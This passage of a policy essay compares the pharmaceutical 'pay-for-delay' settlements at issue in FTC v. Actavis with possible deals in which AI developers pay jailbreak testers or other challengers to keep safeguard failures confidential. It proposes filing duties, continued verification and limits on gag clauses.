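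The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis filed the first application for a generic version in 2003. Paddock filed another, and a third company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of any profit. Solvay sued, and the companies settled in 2006, after the FDA had approved Actavis's product. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year to Actavis for nine years.

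The companies said Solvay was paying for services, such as promoting AndroGel to urologists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, said the services had little value and Solvay was really paying its rivals to stay out of the market. It sued in 2009. A trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the deal kept generics out for no longer than the patent could have.

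In the Supreme Court's majority opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer explained the bargain with the example of a patent that brings its owner an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If a challenger defeats the patent, the owner loses $500 million, most of which goes to buyers through lower prices. If the owner pays the challenger to give up, the two can divide the $500 million, and buyers get none of it.

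A large payment to the first filer may not attract more challengers, even though it suggests that the owner doubts its own patent. Breyer gave two reasons. Later challengers can't earn the 180 days of exclusivity, so they have less to win, and an owner who sues them can delay their FDA approval by roughly 30 months. Paying the first filer therefore removes the challenger that has the strongest motive and is closest to selling a product.

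The Court ruled by five votes to three that competition law can forbid such deals even when they stay within the patent's term. It declined to presume them illegal, so the FTC has to prove harm in each case, and a company can defend a payment by showing that it reflected saved legal costs or fair value for real services. Breyer thought judges could usually decide without ruling on the patent, because a large unexplained payment suggests that the owner has serious doubts about the patent.

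Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. He wrote that an owner might be 95% sure its patent was valid and still pay a lot to avoid the 5% risk of losing it. He also doubted that paying one challenger would be enough, because companies that file on the same first day share the exclusivity, and an average of 11 did so for each drug in 2005. He argued that fewer companies would challenge patents if they could no longer settle for cash.

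### What drug companies did next

A 2003 law requires drug companies to file their patent settlements with the government. The table uses figures from the FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission*. The last column counts settlements that delayed the generic and compensated its maker, excluding those where the only compensation was legal fees of under $7 million.

| Fiscal year | Final settlements | Delay with a larger or different payment |
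|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 13 |
| 2010 | 113 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 0 |

Roberts had predicted that the ruling would discourage settlement, but companies settled more often afterwards. In fiscal 2021, 152 of the 199 settlements delayed the generic without any visible payment to its maker. The ruling probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in payments. A federal appeals court had already called deals with such payments presumptively unlawful in 2012, and the number of these deals more than halved in fiscal 2013, which ended only three months after the Supreme Court's decision.

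Companies may also have made payments smaller and switched to less visible kinds of compensation, as Karas, Anderson and Feldman argue in *Pharmaceutical 'Pay-for-Delay' Reexamined*. The FTC found terms that might have worked as payments in 17 of the 2021 settlements. Eleven of those temporarily limited how much the generic maker could sell. If the limit is tight, the generic maker has little reason to cut its price, because it can sell its small quota at close to the original manufacturer's price, and buyers save almost nothing.

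In other deals the manufacturer promises not to launch its own generic version, which leaves the challenger with more of the market. The FTC ruled against a settlement by Impax Laboratories that combined such a promise with a large payment, and an appeals court upheld the ruling. Deciding whether a term is a disguised payment requires investigating that drug's market, so the zero in the table doesn't prove that the practice has ended.

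Estimates of the harm vary widely. NBER's *'Pay to Delay' Settlements in Patent Litigation* (2016) summarises a study by the economists Eric Helland and Seth Seabury. Without a challenge, a generic version of a drug appeared in 19% of cases. A challenge with no settlement raised that chance by 68 percentage points. A challenge that led to a lawsuit and a settlement hardly raised it at first, and the generic could arrive up to five years later. Helland and Seabury estimated the cost to buyers at $835 million over five years and found little effect in the longer term.

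The study's comparison may exaggerate the effect of settling, because challengers have more reason to settle when the patent is strong, and in those cases the generic might have stayed off the market anyway. The study also covers settlements in general, including those in which nobody paid the challenger.

Feldman (2022), in *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"*, used six methods to estimate the cost of deals that did compensate the challenger. Her totals ranged from $6.2 billion to $37.1 billion a year for 2006 to 2017, compared with the FTC's 2010 estimate of $3.5 billion. She used list prices, which leave out the discounts that insurers negotiate, so the true cost was probably lower. The range is wide partly because it is hard to know when a generic would have arrived without the deal. The evidence that these settlements delay competition is fairly good, but there is no reliable estimate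 of how much they cost.

### What AI developers could offer a challenger

AI developers already use contracts that exchange money for confidentiality, though testers sign the best-documented ones before they have found anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) placed all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the continuing programme that began in July also requires a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms of March 2026 let participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but require permission to disclose anything else about it, including the test questions, how the filters work and who the other participants are.

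These agreements bind the testers who win nothing as well as the winner. If all 13 testers in the example had signed one, the developer would have bought everyone's silence with a single $35,000 prize, even though the silence of one tester who found a flaw could be worth millions. The danger of biological weapons justifies keeping the method secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a safeguard failed. Anthropic's published terms also mention no exception for reports to a regulator, although the full agreement may contain one.

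In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and said that the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

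Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. OpenAI apologised, dropped the threat to equity and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

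Unlike a reverse payment, OpenAI's exit agreements covered everyone who left, including people with nothing damaging to report. This made them more powerful, because they discouraged former employees from sharing evidence against the company's safety claims even if the company didn't know who had it. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to make large sums conditional on silence, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to hide a particular flaw.

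A consulting contract would be a less visible way to pay a challenger. Solvay said that it was paying Actavis for marketing, and an AI developer could similarly pay a challenger $300,000 to "advise on safeguards" while requiring them to keep everything about the model confidential. The same contract could also be an honest purchase of skilled work, since developers have legitimate reasons to hire people who can break their models. The fee and the timing would be the best clues to which it was. For example, a developer would need to explain a contract that paid ten times the usual rate for two weeks' work and was signed the day after the tester reported a flaw.

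A job offer can have the same effect, and its value is even harder to judge, because part of the salary pays for real work. In the closest documented case, the METR assessor was in job talks with Anthropic, though nothing in METR's disclosure suggests that Anthropic offered the job in return for a milder report. Developers can also offer computing credits or early access to models, which resemble the less visible terms in recent drug settlements.

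In none of these AI cases did a developer pay a challenger to suppress a verified flaw. This is only weak evidence that such deals don't happen, because both parties would want to keep them secret. Unlike drug companies, AI developers have no duty to file their settlements.

### The case for letting them settle

A ban on every private agreement could also make a panel investigate facts that the developer and challenger already agree on. A dispute over a jailbreak should cost far less than a drug patent suit, but the investigation could still take substantial work. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months.

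An agreement between the developer and the tester can also speed up a repair. A developer that expects to lose publicly has a reason to dispute every detail of a report. If it cooperates with the tester, the tester can explain the method, suggest related attacks and try the repaired version the same week.

The prospect of a settlement also gives people a stronger motive to challenge. In the cases Roberts cited, generic makers won 82 patent suits and lost 89 over a decade, so a challenger who could settle avoided a roughly even chance of losing. AI testers are less likely to win. If the 13 testers expected the first finder to settle for $1 million instead of winning $35,000, about 500 people would find it worth spending $2,000 on an attempt. But few people have the necessary skills, so much of the extra money would go to testers who would have taken part anyway.

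More testing helps the public only if it leads to a repair or a warning, and a confidential deal guarantees neither. Cash settlements also reward weak challenges. A developer that would lose $20 million if a report were verified has an expected loss of $1 million even if it thinks the chance of verification is only 5%. It could save money by paying the tester any smaller amount to stay silent. A tester who knew this could write an alarming but unsound report and wait for an offer. Limits on paying for silence would therefore protect honest developers from a kind of extortion, as well as the public.

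Breyer pointed out that drug companies can settle without a reverse payment, by letting the generic into the market before the patent expires. Buyers then get some of the benefit of the challenge. In a comparable AI settlement, the developer could accept the finding, correct its claim, pay the bounty and the tester's costs, and agree with the tester on a publication date within the limits of the disclosure rule. The two sides could bargain over timing and money but could not agree to hide the result.

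Developers might run fewer bounties if they could no longer keep every finding confidential. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme already lets researchers publish after coordinating the timing, so at least one developer accepts publication in some areas. If developers no longer wanted to offer some prizes, the levy proposed earlier could pay for them.

### Rules for limiting private deals

The drug figures suggest that requiring companies to file settlements is useful but not enough. Companies had to report their deals throughout the period when payments went from appearing in none of the 14 settlements filed in fiscal 2004 to 33 of 140 in fiscal 2012. The filings still gave the FTC evidence for lawsuits, and later let its staff notice that sales limits were spreading.

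A reporting scheme for AI settlements would need faster publication and a wider definition of a deal than the US scheme for drug patent settlements. The FTC released its figures for fiscal 2018 to 2021 only in January 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Navigating Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements and Reverse Payments* (2025). Since October 2018, drug companies have also had to file related agreements made within 30 days of a settlement, but not later ones. A rule could require AI developers to report, within a month, anything of value they give a challenger in the two years after a challenge, including jobs and computing credits. A public summary would give the amount and purpose without describing the flaw.

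One way to limit settlements is to take the reward away from challengers who settle. Under Hatch-Waxman, a first filer can lose its exclusivity for making an illegal settlement, but only after a final decision that the settlement broke competition law. In the AndroGel case, seven years passed between the settlement and a Supreme Court ruling that only allowed the FTC's lawsuit to continue. AI developers replace models within months, so an AI scheme would need a rule that takes the reward away immediately.

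When a first filer does forfeit its exclusivity, no other generic maker can obtain it, so forfeiture gives nobody a new reason to continue the challenge. Feldman has suggested a "rolling" exclusivity period as one reform. In an AI scheme, the public credit, the retest contract and any share of a penalty could pass to the next verified challenger as soon as the first one made a private deal. That would give the other 12 testers a reason to keep going. It would do less to deter the first tester from settling, since that tester would give up a $30,000 retest contract for an offer of $1 million.

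**Verifying the claim anyway.** It would be more effective for the panel that judges AI claims to finish a case even if the challenger withdraws, because the developer would then have no reason to pay $5.6 million for the withdrawal. The US Patent Office's appeal board can already continue to a final decision after the company that challenged a patent has settled. Similarly, once the AI panel had a complete report, it could run the tests, publish the verdict and apply the usual disclosure rule whether or not the tester still wanted to take part.

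This works well for jailbreaks, because the panel can repeat the method without the tester. It works less well when the evidence is mainly a person's testimony. If an employee says that managers ignored a failed test and then accepts a payment to stop talking about it, the panel may not know which records to request.

**Official consent to withdrawal.** In cases that depend on testimony, an AI scheme could require official consent before a challenger withdraws, as the False Claims Act does. A person who sues under the act on the government's behalf can drop the case only if the court and the attorney general consent in writing and give their reasons. Appeal courts disagree about whether the government keeps this veto after it has declined to take over a case. The AI scheme's panel could ask a departing challenger what the developer had paid or promised, and refuse consent until it had questioned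 the challenger under oath. An overworked panel might approve every request, so it should have to publish its reasons.

A law can also make some gag clauses unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million after the SEC found that it had asked clients to sign settlements that barred them from contacting the agency on their own initiative. California's SB 53 similarly forbids large AI developers from using contracts to prevent employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't cover outside testers.

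An AI rule could void any contract clause that stops a person from reporting a flaw to the panel or a government institute. Developers could still protect their trade secrets from competitors and the press, and the disclosure rule would determine what the public learned. But people may stay silent even when they are free to speak. If a developer is paying a challenger $20,000 a month as a consultant, the challenger has a good reason not to annoy the developer.

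California's AB 824 presumes that a drug settlement is unlawful if the manufacturer compensates a challenger that drops its challenge and agrees to enter the market later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Limits Scope of California's AB 824*. The law goes further than the Supreme Court did, because it makes the companies justify the deal instead of requiring a regulator to prove harm. A violator can be fined up to three times the value it received or $20 million, whichever is greater.

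A fine of three times the payment deters a deal only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. At a 20% chance, a tester who took $1 million to stay silent would face an expected fine of $600,000 and still come out $400,000 ahead. The $20 million alternative raises the expected fine to as much as $4 million, but few testers could pay a fine that large. An AI law should therefore place the large fine on the developer.

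The Association for Accessible Medicines sued over AB 824, arguing that California can't regulate deals made in other states. In February 2025 a federal judge let the law stand only within California, and the state appealed the next month, according to Law360's *Assoc. for Accessible Medicines v. Becerra*. *California defends pay-for-delay law at US Ninth Circuit* (Wilts, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the state's arguments in May 2026. A state law on AI settlements could meet the same objection even though many developers have their headquarters in California, because a developer and a tester could sign their agreement elsewhere. A federal law would avoid that problem. So would a scheme that developers had to join before selling models to the government, since its rules could cover settlements signed anywhere.

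**Several eligible challengers.** Treating all complete reports filed within two weeks of a model's release as simultaneous, as proposed earlier, would also make it harder for a developer to buy silence. If each finder has a 70% chance of accepting a payment and decides independently, the developer would succeed 70% of the time with one finder but only 34% of the time with three (0.7³). This protection is limited. In the AndroGel case, Solvay reached agreements with all of its initial challengers, and testers who know one another could also negotiate together.

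For jailbreaks, continued verification should be the main limit on settlements, supported by a duty to file agreements and a ban on clauses that stop reports to the panel. Requiring official consent is justified mainly for testimony. The scheme should also let all participants in a developer's own bounty send their findings to the panel. Otherwise, the bounty's confidentiality agreement would keep those findings from the panel before any of the other rules applied.

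The hardest deals to prevent are those made before the tester has filed anything, because the panel can't continue a test it doesn't know about and neither party wants to report the payment. Competition authorities have a similar problem with secret price-fixing, and they offer leniency to the first company that confesses. An AI law could let a tester who had accepted money for silence report the deal, keep the money and publish under the normal rules, while the developer paid the fine. A developer would then have to worry that any tester it paid might reveal the deal. To avoid encouraging extortion, the law should deny this protection to a tester who had asked for the payment or threatened to publish without it.
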